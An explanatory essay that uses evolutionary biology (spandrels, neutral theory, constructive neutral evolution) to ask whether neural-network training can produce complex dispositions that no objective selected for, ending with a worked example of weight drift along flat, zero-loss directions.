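# Can training give AI models complex dispositions that no objective selected for?

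## What would it mean for training to produce a disposition that nothing selected for?

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text and outputs a probability for each word or word-piece (token) that might come next. Developers choose an objective, which is a rule for scoring the network's outputs, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the score. The finished model has dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain situations, including situations that never arose in training.

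People usually explain a model's dispositions by its training objective. If a chatbot flatters its users, they assume that flattery earned it a better score. Biologists have long explained traits in a similar way, by the advantage that made them spread, and they have argued about this habit for decades because evolution also produces traits by chance and as side effects of other traits. Whether training does the same is mostly an empirical question, but answering it requires a clear definition of what it means for training to select for something.

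### How training changes a network

The loss is a number that measures how badly the network did on some data. During pretraining, the first and longest stage for a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next in a text. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training moves every weight a small step the other way:

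new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Calculating the gradient over all the data at every step would take too much compute, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample. Each step is therefore slightly off in a different way, and this randomness is called SGD noise. The starting weights are also random. A number called the seed determines a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs with the same data and objective but different seeds end with different weights.

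After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of example answers for it to imitate. Many models then go through reinforcement learning. The model generates complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a scoring rule gives each one a reward. Training makes the tokens of the high-scoring rollouts more probable.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to distinguish selection *of* a thing from selection *for* a property. Discs with holes divide a closed cylinder into levels, and the holes get narrower toward the bottom. Someone puts in balls of several sizes and shakes. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) recounts a version in which only the smallest balls reach the lowest level, and the smallest balls happen to be the green ones. There was selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* smallness,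 because the balls fell through the holes due to their size and not their color.

*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) draws the biological distinction between selection of a trait and selection for it. Selection of a trait means only that individuals with the trait have higher average fitness than those without it, while selection for a trait means that having it causes them to survive and reproduce better. For example, every animal whose heart pumps blood also has a heart that makes a thumping noise. There was selection of both traits but selection for only the pumping, because the noise didn't help animals survive.

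The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that this contrast is real. They argued that natural selection has no mind, so when two traits always occur together, nothing could make it true that selection favored one and not the other. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, answers that this is an ordinary causal claim and that experiments can provide evidence for or against it. An experimenter could muffle the heart's noise while it keeps pumping, then stop the pumping but keep the noise, and see how the animal fares in each case. Geneticists routinely do something similar when they knock out one of two genes that are always inherited together. Sober's answer seems right, and it applies with more force to neural networks than to animals, because anyone who has the weights can alter one part and recompute the loss.

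A trait's own effect on success can also differ from its overall relation to success. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* discusses an experiment on water boatmen, insects whose males have a clawlike segment on the front legs. When males competed directly, a large segment lowered mating success and a large body raised it. Large bodies tended to come with large segments, so the two effects cancelled and segment size showed no net relation to success. Selection was still acting on segment size, but someone who looked only at which males won would have missed it.

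### The same distinction for gradients

Carrying this over takes a little calculus. Let T₁ be a number that measures some trait of a network, say its probability of refusing a certain kind of request, and suppose the loss L depends on the weights through several such traits, T₁, T₂ and so on. With step size η, one training step changes the first trait by approximately

ΔT₁ ≈ −η (∂L/∂T₁) |∇T₁|² − η Σⱼ (∂L/∂Tⱼ) (∇T₁ · ∇Tⱼ) + noise

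where the sum runs over the other traits and ∇T is the direction in weight space that raises T fastest. The first term is the trait's own effect on the loss. The sum holds the effects of the other traits, which spill over onto T₁ to the degree that the same weights control both. The last term comes from the random choice of data. Add up these changes over the whole run, add the value that T₁ had at the starting weights, and the result is the trait's final value, as far as the small-step approximation holds. Training selected for the trait if the first term moved the weights toward it. Geneticists keep similar books: as Jeler explains, they divide the total effect of selection on a trait into direct selection and what reaches it through correlated traits.

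A model trained on computer code closes the brackets it opens. Each missing bracket in its predictions directly increases its loss, so this is a clear case of selection for a trait.

Suppose developers fine-tune a chatbot to answer French questions in short paragraphs, and it starts answering Portuguese questions in short paragraphs too. Because the fine-tuning data contained no Portuguese, the Portuguese habit cannot have lowered the fine-tuning loss. It is a by-product of mechanisms the model uses for both languages. Sober's biological parallel is pleiotropy, where one gene has two effects and only one of them has to be useful.

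Reinforcement learning can produce unselected traits in a different way. Suppose a rollout solves an arithmetic problem correctly and happens to open with the word "Right". The reward applies to the whole rollout, so training makes the opening more probable along with the correct steps. If the opening has no effect on correctness, these updates would cancel out over a great many rollouts, but over a few dozen they may not. Such a trait is a hitchhiker, the word biologists use for a neutral or harmful gene that spreads because it sits next to a favored one on the chromosome. In the equation above, hitchhiking is part of the noise, because the link between the two traits comes from the sample rather than the network.

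Finally, imagine two image classifiers that differ only in their seeds and do equally well on photographs of cats and dogs. Shown static, one answers "cat" and the other "dog". No training picture looked like static, so the loss didn't favor either answer. This is an example of drift, which is change by chance among states that the objective scores equally. Drift here also includes effects left over from the starting weights, which may have made "cat" the likelier answer before training began. Real cases are seldom pure drift. The answer to static probably depends partly on what the network learned about fur, which would make it partly a by-product.

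The reason a trait persists can also differ from the reason it arose. *Consciousness at sea* gives the example of feathers, which may first have spread because they kept animals warm and only later have served for flight. Biologists call this exaptation, or co-option. The same could happen to the idle "Right" if the model came to rely on that token as a cue for working step by step. Training would then select for keeping the word, even though it first appeared by luck. Explaining why a model has a trait therefore requires explaining both how it arose and why it persists.

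### Unselected is not the same as unintended

Models often surprise their developers, but a developer's surprise at a disposition is poor evidence that nothing selected for it. If human raters tend to prefer confident answers, reinforcement learning on their scores will make a chatbot sound confident, even where it is wrong. No one wanted that, but the reward selected for it, because confident answers scored higher and this caused the model to give more of them. Imitation has the same effect on a smaller scale. If the people who write the fine-tuning answers overuse semicolons, a model that does the same gets a lower loss, so training selects for the habit even though no one intended it.

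A trait can also be unselected but welcome, as the short Portuguese paragraphs were. Many well-known embarrassing behaviors of AI systems arose because training effectively optimized a bad objective, so they don't support the idea that training produces traits at random.

### The attack on adaptationism, and the reply

The classic argument against explaining every trait by selection is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, an essay by the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1979). It begins with St. Mark's Cathedral in Venice, whose central dome rests on round arches. Where the arches meet at right angles, they leave four tapering triangular spaces, which Gould and Lewontin call spandrels. Each one holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water from a biblical river. The spaces are a by-product of resting a dome on arches,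 but the mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might suppose the architect made the spaces for the pictures.

According to the essay, biologists keep making the visitor's mistake. They break an organism into traits and invent an advantage for each, and when one story fails they try another of the same sort. The essay's best example is a study of mountain bluebirds. David Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice after. The resident males attacked the dummy, and their own mates, less each time. Barash concluded that males guard against adultery when it could still reduce the number of offspring they fathered. But the birds might have recognized the dummy from before, and Barash never ran the obvious control of showing a male the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid. When other researchers repeated the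 work on a related species and found no such guarding, they proposed a new adaptive story that fit both results.

Gould and Lewontin accepted that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution, but objected that biologists who explained traits by selection never accepted any other explanation. They also objected to the first step of such explanations, dividing the organism into traits. A chin, for example, results from the interaction of two growth fields in the jaw, though it looks like a trait with its own purpose. The same problem arises in the equation for gradients, where the split between a trait's own effect and its neighbors' effects depends on which traits someone chose to list.

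The philosopher Daniel Dennett disputed the cathedral example. The curved triangles under the dome are properly called pendentives, and Dennett (1996), in *One Fan's Pratfalls*, calls them "one of many options" for holding up a dome. If "spandrel" means the pendentive, it is an adaptation, because the builders chose it. If it means whatever fills the gap, it is inevitable, but trivially so. The engineering historian Robert Mark added that pendentives carry the dome's load, correcting Dennett's own account, and Dennett gladly accepted the correction. But the structural point also counts against Dennett, because according to Steadman, in *The spandrels of San Marco (or rather, the pendentives)*, the brackets and small corner arches Dennett had proposed as alternatives would have worked only for much smaller domes.

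Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, defines spandrels as forms and spaces that arise as necessary by-products of another design decision, not as adaptations for their own direct usefulness. Gould argues that San Marco would inevitably have four roughly triangular spandrels, whatever form the masonry took.

Both of them have a point, because they are explaining different features. A dome on four arches must leave four gaps, but how to fill them was a choice. Similarly, a neural network returns some output for every possible input, so it must behave in some way in situations that training never covered. That doesn't make any *particular* behavior there inevitable, or an accident. A by-product explanation has to show how the behavior is connected to whatever training did favor. *Consciousness at sea* holds biologists to the same standard, since "by-product"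 can be as lazy an answer as "adaptation".

### What counts as complex

Dennett grants that all biologists accept the existence of undesigned traits, and says they disagree about how much those traits matter. Much of the disagreement is about complexity. According to a letter answering Gould in the New York Review of Books, natural selection is the only known cause of complex design, so a complex organ is itself a reason to look for an advantage.

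A disposition is "complex" here if it has many parts that depend on one another. A chatbot's habit of saying "certainly" too often is not complex, because a small shift in a few probabilities would account for it. A model has a complex disposition if it estimates who is reading, picks an answer to suit that reader, and keeps its later answers consistent with the first, since each of these steps would lose its point without the others. Long output isn't evidence of complexity, because a model stuck repeating one sentence for ten pages is doing something very simple. Complicated internal machinery isn't either, because it can produce plain behavior.

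By-products of selection can be complex without being very mysterious. Compton, Ågren and colleagues (2024), in *The Elephant and the Spandrel*, argue that the low cancer rates of animals such as elephants may come from selection for maintaining tissue in general, rather than against cancer specifically. The gene BRCA2, known for its role in breast cancer, has relatives in fungi, where it works in cell division for reproduction. In the evolutionary model of *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, the expansion of the human brain is a by-product of selection for ovarian follicles. The claim about cancer is an interpretation and the claim about the brain is a result within a model, so neither is settled. But in both, the complex trait gets its complexity from something that selection did build or from the way bodies develop. It is much harder to believe that a complex trait arose by drift alone,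 because it would have neither source.

Two positions are therefore worth testing against each other. The first is that what training rewards explains a model's traits. Chance decides details, such as which weights do which job, and training has side effects, but any trait with many cooperating parts exists because it, or something close to it, improved the score. Dennett takes a similar view of biology, where random drift can account for much of the variation in genes but contribute little to design. If the first position is right, the objective is a good first guide to a model's dispositions, and perhaps to its goals.

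The second position is that much of a model is accidental. Some traits are left over from the starting weights, some were reinforced because they happened to appear in successful samples, and some are habits that the objective neither favored nor removed. The modest version of this position is compatible with the first, since the accidents might all be tics. The ambitious version is that accidents can accumulate into elaborate dispositions. That requires a mechanism by which random changes build up structure and are not later undone. Biologists have proposed such a mechanism, called constructive neutral evolution.

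## How does evolution build complexity without selecting for it?

Accidental changes can accumulate only if selection doesn't remove them first. In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that selection leaves most changes in proteins and DNA alone, because they make too little difference to survival or reproduction. That explains how unselected changes persist, but no one set out in general terms how they might build complexity until thirty years later.

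### Drift and the limits of selection

A mutation starts in one individual. Its share of the population rises and falls over the generations, partly because it affects how many offspring its carriers have and partly by luck. Most new mutations disappear, but a few spread until every member of the population carries them, which geneticists call fixation.

*Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* (Palazzo and Kejiou, 2022) recounts the findings that overturned biologists' assumption that when a mutation spreads through a whole population, selection is usually the cause. Emile Zuckerkandl and Linus Pauling compared hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, across species and found that the number of differences between two species matched how long ago they had split from a common ancestor. Other researchers found far more protein variation within species than the models of the time predicted.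 Kimura calculated that if selection had driven all of these changes, more individuals would have had to die or fail to reproduce than a species could withstand, so most of the changes had to be neutral.

The arithmetic of neutral change is simple. Take a population of N individuals with one copy of a gene each, and suppose a newborn has probability μ of carrying a new neutral mutation in that gene. Each generation then brings Nμ new mutations. No copy of the gene has an advantage over the others, so each has probability 1/N of being the one whose descendants eventually take over. Neutral mutations therefore reach fixation at a rate of

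Nμ × 1/N = μ

per generation. The population size cancels out, which helps to explain why differences between species can build up at a steady rate.

Kimura also showed that a mutation doesn't have to be exactly neutral to behave as if it were. Let s be the proportion by which a mutation raises or lowers its carriers' average number of offspring, and let Nₑ be the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that breed at random with one another. Luck decides the mutation's fate if

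|s| < 1/Nₑ

Palazzo and Kejiou put the effective population size of humans at about 10,000. Selection therefore can't reliably remove a human mutation that reduces its carriers' offspring by less than one in 10,000. Tomoko Ohta, Kimura's colleague, developed this idea into the nearly neutral theory. Under this theory, many mutations are slightly harmful, and whether they spread or vanish depends on population size.

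Population size matters a great deal near this threshold. In the simple population above, Kimura's formula for the probability that a new mutation reaches fixation is

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

In a population of 1,000, a mutation that reduces the number of offspring by 0.01% is about 90% as likely to reach fixation as a neutral mutation. In a population of 100,000, it is about 24 million times less likely to reach fixation than a neutral one. Biological drift can therefore move a population between states that are only nearly equal in fitness, and the difference can be larger when the population is smaller.

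DNA sequencing later confirmed one of the theory's main predictions, that changes become fixed faster in DNA that does little, such as the remains of dead genes. Some geneticists still hold that most mutations spread as hitchhikers. Palazzo and Kejiou reply that these mutations are still nearly neutral themselves, and that a lot of hitchhiking would lower the effective population size and so weaken selection further. They also say that the influence of neutral evolution on whole-organism traits, as opposed to molecules, is poorly understood.

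Neutral changes alone produce little complexity. A protein with a hundred harmless substitutions still works in much the same way. Complexity requires parts that come to depend on one another.

### From a chance contact to a dependency

In 1918 the geneticist Hermann Muller described how a part can become essential without ever having improved anything. The part arrives while the system still works without it, and then the rest of the system changes so that it no longer does. Walsh (2026), in *Neutrally Evolving Interlocking Complexity in the Quandary Den*, treats constructive neutral evolution as a more recent version of this idea. Patrick Covello and Michael Gray sketched it in 1993 for one strange system, RNA editing, and Arlin Stoltzfus generalized it and gave it its name in 1999. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit (2025), in *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour*, explain the process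 with two proteins:

1. Protein A does a useful job, and protein B does a different one. Their shapes happen to fit together, so B sticks to A, with no effect on how well A works.
2. A mutation changes the shape of A. On its own, the altered A would fail at its job, and selection would remove the mutation.
3. B happens to hold the altered A in a working shape. The mutation is therefore harmless, and by luck it drifts to fixation.
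4. Every member of the population now needs B to stick to A. If a later mutation loosens the contact, A stops working, so purifying selection removes that mutation.

The cell does exactly what it did before, but it now needs two proteins working together to do what one used to do alone. Selection never favored this more complex arrangement over the simpler one. The contact between the proteins arose by chance, as a spandrel of their shapes, and it persists because losing it would harm the cell. An experimenter who broke the contact today would see that harm and might easily conclude that B evolved to help A.

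Chance contacts like the one in step 1 seem to be common. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit cite recent estimates that as many as 20% of interactions between proteins may be neutral. Step 3 requires more luck, because B has to make up for the particular damage that A suffers. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit also cite an estimate that 90% of substitutions in protein evolution are harmless only in combination with certain other genes. But that figure covers every kind of combination, so we can't tell from it how often a second protein compensates for damage to the first.

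*Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) divides the process into five ingredients, including drift and purifying selection, which Stoltzfus had left implicit. The table applies all five to proteins A and B and to an accidentally duplicated gene, the most common example in the literature.

| Ingredient | Meaning | Proteins A and B | A duplicated gene |
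|---|---|---|---|
| Excess capacity | An ability that the system has but doesn't need | B can stabilize a damaged A | The cell has a spare copy |
| Epistasis | A mutation's effect depends on the other genes present | Damage to A is harmless while B sticks to it | Damage to one copy is harmless while the other works |
| Drift | Change by chance | The damaged A spreads by luck | The damaged copy spreads by luck |
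| Biased variation | Some changes are more common than others | Further mutations are likelier to damage A than to repair it | Mutations break functions more often than they create them |
| Purifying selection | Removal of changes that damage an existing function | Cells that lose the contact do badly | Once each copy has lost a different function, cells need both |

In this theory, help evolves before it is needed. Some genes in the mold *Neurospora* contain introns, stretches that the cell has to cut out of the RNA copy before using it. Certain introns cut themselves out, while others need a protein called CYT-18. Stoltzfus proposed that CYT-18 could help before any intron needed it. In some species CYT-18 binds to such introns without contributing to their removal, so the binding may well be older than the need for it. In the more familiar account, an intron lost its ability to cut itself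 out, the defect spread, and selection later favored CYT-18 as a repair. Michael Gray and colleagues object that a harmful defect would probably have vanished long before the repair evolved.

### The odds of going back

The process could stop after one round, or the mutation in A could reverse. Supporters of the theory expect the process to continue because there are usually more ways to deepen a dependency than to undo it. For example, single-celled organisms called ciliates keep one version of their genome with the pieces of many genes in the wrong order, and unscramble them to make a working version. Once a cell has the machinery to do this, moving a piece does little harm. Far more mutations can move a piece than can put it back in exactly the right place.

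Suppose 20 equally likely changes would deepen a dependency and only one would undo it. The next change then deepens it with probability 20/21, or about 95%. If the odds stay the same after every change, the probability that a system with n layers of dependency ever loses them all is (1/20)ⁿ, which is 1 in 20 for one layer and 1 in 8,000 for three. Biologists call this process a ratchet because each step is reversible, but the whole sequence very probably won't reverse.

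### Evidence from molecules

*Trypanosoma brucei*, the parasite that causes sleeping sickness, has genes whose RNA copies the cell must edit before it can use them. According to Catherall-Ostler and Dixit, over 1,000 short guide RNAs and 70 proteins correct the copies by inserting and deleting one of RNA's four letters at more than 3,000 places. The edited copies produce ordinary proteins, which related organisms make without any editing.

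It is hard to see what advantage the parasite gets from such a detour. On the neutral account, enzymes that had other functions happened to be able to edit RNA, and one guide RNA was enough for editing to begin. Editing made errors in the genes harmless, so they accumulated until the cell depended on it. This is plausible, but Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that it relies more on logic than on experiments. Other biologists have proposed that selection favored editing, for example as a source of genetic variation. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues think selection probably made the editing machinery more efficient later.

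Stronger evidence comes from rebuilding extinct proteins and testing them. The V-ATPase is a pump that makes compartments inside cells acidic by moving protons across a membrane, and part of it is a ring of proteins. Animals build the ring from two kinds of protein, Vma3 and Vma16. Fungi also use a third, Vma11, and need all three. In *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012) investigated how Vma11 became essential. They compared 139 modern sequences to infer the most probable ancestral ones, made the corresponding genes, and put them into yeast that lacked ring genes of its own. Yeast with a broken ring can't grow with a lot of calcium chloride present, so growth showed whether an ancestral protein could replace a missing modern one.

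Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single gene that duplicated before the last common ancestor of all fungi, about 800 million years ago. The reconstructed protein from before the duplication could replace either of them, and partly replaced both at once. Together with the reconstructed ancestor of Vma16, it restored growth in yeast that lacked all three proteins. Each reconstructed protein from after the duplication could replace only its own modern counterpart.

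To find out why, Finnigan and colleagues fused ancestral proteins to one side or the other of Vma16, which fixed their position in the ring. The older protein worked on both sides. Its two descendants, Vma3 and Vma11, worked on only one side each, on opposite sides, because each had lost the ability to form contacts that the other could still form. These losses made the ring more complex, since a complete ring now needed both proteins. Very few mutations were necessary. Introducing one historical mutation into the older protein stopped it from acting as Vma3, and introducing another greatly reduced its ability to act as Vma11.

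Those losses may not have been neutral. Finnigan and colleagues found no new function in the three-part ring, but they allow that specialization might have increased fitness. Growth tests on plates are far too coarse to settle this, because in a fungus with an effective population of a million, selection can act on a difference of one offspring in a million. The experiment does show that decay alone was enough to make the third protein necessary, which is the part of the theory that seemed least likely.

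Something similar may have happened several times. von der Dunk and Snel (2020), in *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication*, searched the genomes of 90 species and found at least eight other lineages in which the same gene had duplicated and the copies had diverged similarly. The seven most consistent differences were all on the sides where neighboring proteins in the ring touch. They generally consider near-neutral evolution a less likely explanation the more often the same changes recur, but they attribute the pattern in this gene to relaxed purifying selection on the contact surfaces, as one would expect if the contacts had decayed.

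In 2020 Georg Hochberg, Joseph Thornton and colleagues described a ratchet that doesn't need gene duplication. Many proteins work in pairs or larger groups for no known reason. A single protein in water needs a surface mostly compatible with water, or it becomes unstable and clumps. When two proteins pair up, the surfaces between them are shielded, so mutations that make those surfaces water-repellent do no harm. Such mutations occur often enough to accumulate, and eventually the proteins can't separate without becoming unstable and clumping. The team reconstructed ancient steroid hormone receptors and found that exposing the hidden surface made the protein less stable and caused clumping, although pairing made no detectable contribution to the receptor's function.

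Most of the hundreds of protein families in the team's database showed signs of the same process. According to UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity*, Hochberg concludes that cells have probably accumulated a huge number of such complexes, many of which never did anything useful. But the water-repellent surfaces found in the database can't show that a complex is useless, because they would accumulate in useful complexes too.

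Philippe Després and colleagues (2024) took a more direct approach by experimenting on gene duplication and mutations that compensate for one another. According to Walsh, the gene copies divided the original function between them. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit cite the work as an experimental demonstration of constructive neutral evolution.

Vertebrate hemoglobin consists of four protein units. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues describe a reconstruction of its history in which the first step, from single units to pairs, may have been neutral. The next step, from pairs to groups of four, was useful immediately because it made the units cooperate, so that binding oxygen at one site makes binding at the others easier. The groups of four could not have formed without the pairs, so selection may have co-opted a structure that arose by chance.

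These ratchets can also run backward. The spliceosome, which removes introns in animals, plants and fungi, contains five RNA molecules and over a hundred proteins. Vosseberg and Snel (2017), in *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis*, argue that it grew mainly by neutral evolution out of introns that once removed themselves. It became more complex in animals and plants but shrank in lineages with compact genomes. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues point out that bacteria, which often have the largest effective populations, tend to have streamlined molecular machines. That fits Kimura's threshold, because in a very large population selection can act against a superfluous part even if it is only slightly harmful.

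### Ratchet or random wandering?

The biochemist Dave Speijer has criticized constructive neutral evolution. As Catherall-Ostler and Dixit put the objection, the theory may be only a complicated way of saying that neutral mutations can drift, which everyone already knew. W. Ford Doolittle and colleagues published a reply. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit cite them for the argument that complexity should increase whenever more of the possible mutations add to it than reduce it. Such an imbalance gives drift a direction that it lacks by itself.

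This partly answers Speijer, but the imbalance is weaker than the word "ratchet" suggests. Suppose 21 light switches start with only one on, and we repeatedly flip one at random. The first flip turns another switch on with probability 20/21, the same odds as in the example above, even though every flip is easy to undo. As more switches come on, more flips turn one off, and the number on soon hovers around ten or eleven, because far more arrangements have about half the switches on than have just one on. A strict ratchet would push the number beyond that range and keep it there.

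Random change alone can make a system more complex. If adding a useless part to a working solution doesn't break it, there are more working solutions with extra parts than without, and random change will tend to find them. Walsh built the Quandary Den, a simple computer game, to distinguish this effect from a true ratchet. A team of characters fights opponents who stand still on a grid and keep firing in one direction. Each character has a gene, a string of letters that lists its moves and attacks in order. A team does best if it defeats its opponents without losing any health.

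Walsh first evolved a team with one gene until it achieved the highest possible score. After that, every reproduction had a 1% chance of adding a gene and a separate 1% chance of removing one. In half the experiments, any change that lowered the score was fatal, which is the strictest form of purifying selection. In the other half, every change survived. Walsh ran 64 trials for each of 24 combinations of rules, which set the characters' attack range, their starting positions, whether new genes were copies or random strings, and whether teammates could hit one another.

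Under most rules, teams under purifying selection ended up with fewer genes than teams under no selection. To predict the team sizes that random wandering would produce, Walsh generated random teams of various sizes and counted how many of each size played well enough. Evolved teams were larger than predicted in only two of the 24 combinations of rules. In both, teammates could hit one another, everyone started in the same place, and new genes were copies of old ones. The two differed only in the characters' attack range. Short-range teams with a perfect score were too rare to count, so Walsh instead compared short-range teams that scored at least half the maximum.

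The ratchet works because the game ends once the opponents are beaten. Each gene also lists moves for after that point, which its character never makes. Mutations to these unused moves do no harm, even if they would make the characters attack one another. But if one character is removed, the fight lasts longer, so the others reach those moves and start hitting their own side. Removing a single character could lower a team's score by more than the maximum score. A team could always safely add a copied gene, because the new character starts out acting exactly like an existing one. If the new character shortened the fight, even more moves went unused.

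The hidden attacks are dispositions that selection never acted on, because the situation that would reveal them never came up. The unused moves decayed into random violence, so the attacks are not very sophisticated. The complexity is in the dependency that keeps them from happening.

Many of the other teams became interdependent more loosely. The characters divided the necessary attacks among themselves, so the number of essential genes rose, but a random new gene could generally replace any one of them. Walsh repeated the main experiment with 64 random arrangements of opponents and got consistent results. Some trials got stuck and had to start again, which may have hidden more extreme outcomes. Walsh also used a population of one, and considers the characters more like proteins than people.

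If cells resemble this game at all, Speijer's objection is right about many cases and wrong about some. A ratchet requires something that conceals damage and can't then be removed without exposing it, so a rise in the number of parts, even essential ones, isn't enough to establish one. RNA editing has that structure, as Walsh notes, and so do the water-repellent surfaces between paired proteins. How often these conditions are met in nature is unknown, and Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues concede that the theory is still largely verbal and lacks the mathematics to predict how often they would be.

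### Can behavior become complex this way?

In most of the molecular cases, complicated machinery produces a simple result. The trypanosome makes ordinary proteins, and the fungal ring pumps protons. This is expected under the theory, because purifying selection keeps the output the same while the number of parts producing it grows. The theory therefore explains complicated mechanisms much better than complicated behavior, but Catherall-Ostler and Dixit argue that it can explain both.

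Their main example is the egg-laying ritual of stingless bees. In one *Melipona* species, the workers building a royal cell bow to the queen, who taps them on the head. The workers tremble, dash in and out of the cell and fill it with food. One of them lays an egg, which the queen eats before laying her own. The ritual varies among the roughly 30 species of the genus *Plebeia*. In some the queen and workers grasp each other, in some they push each other, and in others they do both or neither. In many species the workers turn their heads slowly from side to side and then freeze, as if hypnotized.

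Catherall-Ostler and Dixit suggest that the ritual began when workers touched the queen with their antennae to signal that a cell was ready. This signal gave her a strong urge to lay. In their account, a mutation then made workers dart at the queen after touching her. Darting is normally aggressive and could have started a fight, but a queen intent on laying would ignore it. The mutation would therefore have been harmless and could have spread by drift, and other odd gestures could have followed in the same way.

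This might well explain why the ritual is so long, but it doesn't describe a ratchet. Darting is harmless only because of the signal before it. Since nothing comes to depend on darting, a mutation that removed it would be as harmless as the one that added it. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit say that a step can be undone only by reversing the original mutation, but any mutation that disrupted darting would also undo it, and mutations disrupt functions more easily than they create them. They accept that such a bias would make a system simpler over time. They also report that queens placed among workers of another species often still lay, which suggests that the individual steps aren't essential. The ritual then looks like a series of optional gestures, more like the light switches than the fungal ring.

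Burying beetles are a better example. The parents feed their young partly digested carrion. In some species the larvae can survive without this care, but those of *Nicrophorus orbicollis* generally die without their parents' oral fluids, even when experimenters give them liquefied carrion. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit propose that parents first passed on these fluids by accident, while feeding themselves. In their account, the fluids masked mutations that weakened the larvae's jaws or digestion, the mutations spread, and the larvae came to need the help. Here one behavior does depend on another. Experiments support the masking step, since beetle populations with parental care carried more genetic variation and quickly lost much of it when researchers removed the parents. But no one has shown that the dependency arose by drift. Selection might equally have favored larvae that saved energy by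 leaving digestion to their parents.

For broader evidence, Catherall-Ostler and Dixit draw on a study of animal signals by Terry Ord and Joan Garcia-Porta, which compared a neutral model with several adaptive ones for 13 features, including the length of frog calls and the number of head bobs in lizard displays. In Catherall-Ostler and Dixit's table, the neutral model ranks first for only seven of the 13, second for four and third for two, although they write that it consistently did better. They also list six cases in which drift explained differences in signals and adaptive hypotheses failed, but they included only cases with that outcome, so we can't tell from the list how common it is. Even if the neutral model had clearly done best, we still wouldn't know whether a ratchet was involved, because a call can get longer without any part of it becoming necessary to another.

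Catherall-Ostler and Dixit themselves raise the main reason for doubt: whole-body behavior takes time and energy, so fewer behavioral variants than molecular ones may be truly neutral. They reply that single genes sometimes have large effects on behavior, and that many small neutral mutations could have the same effect as one large one. This shows that the process is possible, which they rightly count as progress in a field where most people recognize only selection as a source of complex behavior. The process remains a hypothesis, with good evidence for some of its parts but little for the whole. They say the best support would be observing a behavior become more complex in this way, or finding a trace in the genome that no other process leaves.

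## Do a network's weights drift once the loss is flat?

Constructive neutral evolution requires drift, because neutral mutations have to spread through a population by chance before anything can come to depend on them. A neural network has no population, and on average each training step moves the weights toward lower loss. For something similar to happen in training, the weights would have to keep moving in directions that don't affect the loss after it had stopped falling.

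### Many solutions with the same loss

A network with only two weights is enough to show what happens. It multiplies its input by a and then by b. There is one training example, with input 1 and correct answer, or label, 1. The network outputs ab, so the loss, half the squared error, is

L = ½(ab − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, so a = 2 and b = ½ is as good as a = b = 1. These solutions form a curve, and moving along it changes the weights without changing the loss. Such a direction is called a flat direction.

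Large networks have many flat directions, in which the weights can change without changing the loss. Fitting n examples exactly means solving n equations, with the network's D weights as the unknowns. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, explain that if the equations are independent, the solutions form a smooth surface with D − n dimensions. In that case, a network with a million weights that exactly fits 10,000 examples has 990,000 independent flat directions. The surface may have several separate pieces, but researchers have often found simple low-loss paths between solutions.

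Some flat directions have no effect on behavior. Every network on the curve ab = 1 computes the same function, because its output always equals its input. Other flat directions preserve the answers on the training examples but change the answers to other inputs. For example, a network that fits twelve points on a graph could draw many different lines between them. Only movement in the second kind of flat direction can change a disposition.

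Exact gradient descent doesn't move along the curve, because the gradient there is zero. On the way to the curve it changes both weights, but if the steps are very small, a² and b² change at the same rate:

rate of change of a² = rate of change of b² = −2ab(ab − 1)

The imbalance a² − b² therefore keeps its starting value. A run that starts at a = 2, b = 0 ends near a = 2.06, b = 0.49, while a run that starts at a = b = 0.1 ends at a = b = 1. Both reach zero loss, but their final weights differ because their starting imbalances were different.

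The same happens in real networks. In an attention layer, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, the attention scores depend on two weight matrices, called query and key, only through their product. According to *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026), gradient descent with infinitely small steps conserves a similar imbalance between any two matrices that affect the loss only through their product.

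### How noise produces motion with a direction

Now suppose the label is noisy. At each step it is 1 plus a random error, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. Let r be the residual, the output minus the noisy label, and let η be the learning rate, which is another name for the step size. One step of training gives

new a = a − ηrb

new b = b − ηra

When we square both and subtract, the terms in r cancel and those in r² remain:

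new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²)

The factor depends only on r², so the imbalance shrinks a little whether the label was too high or too low. If the weights start at a = 2 and b = ½, the imbalance is 3.75. With η = 0.1 and r² averaging 0.25, each step removes about 0.25% of the imbalance, which halves about every 277 steps. After 1,000 steps the weights are near a = 1.08 and b = 0.93, and they continue toward a = b = 1.

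The point a = b = 1 is the flattest on the curve. Moving the weights a small distance d straight across the curve raises the loss by about ½(a² + b²)d², so a² + b² measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. This sum is 4.25 at the starting point and 2 at a = b = 1, its lowest value on the curve. The noise moves the weights steadily toward flatter solutions even though it is equally likely to be positive or negative.

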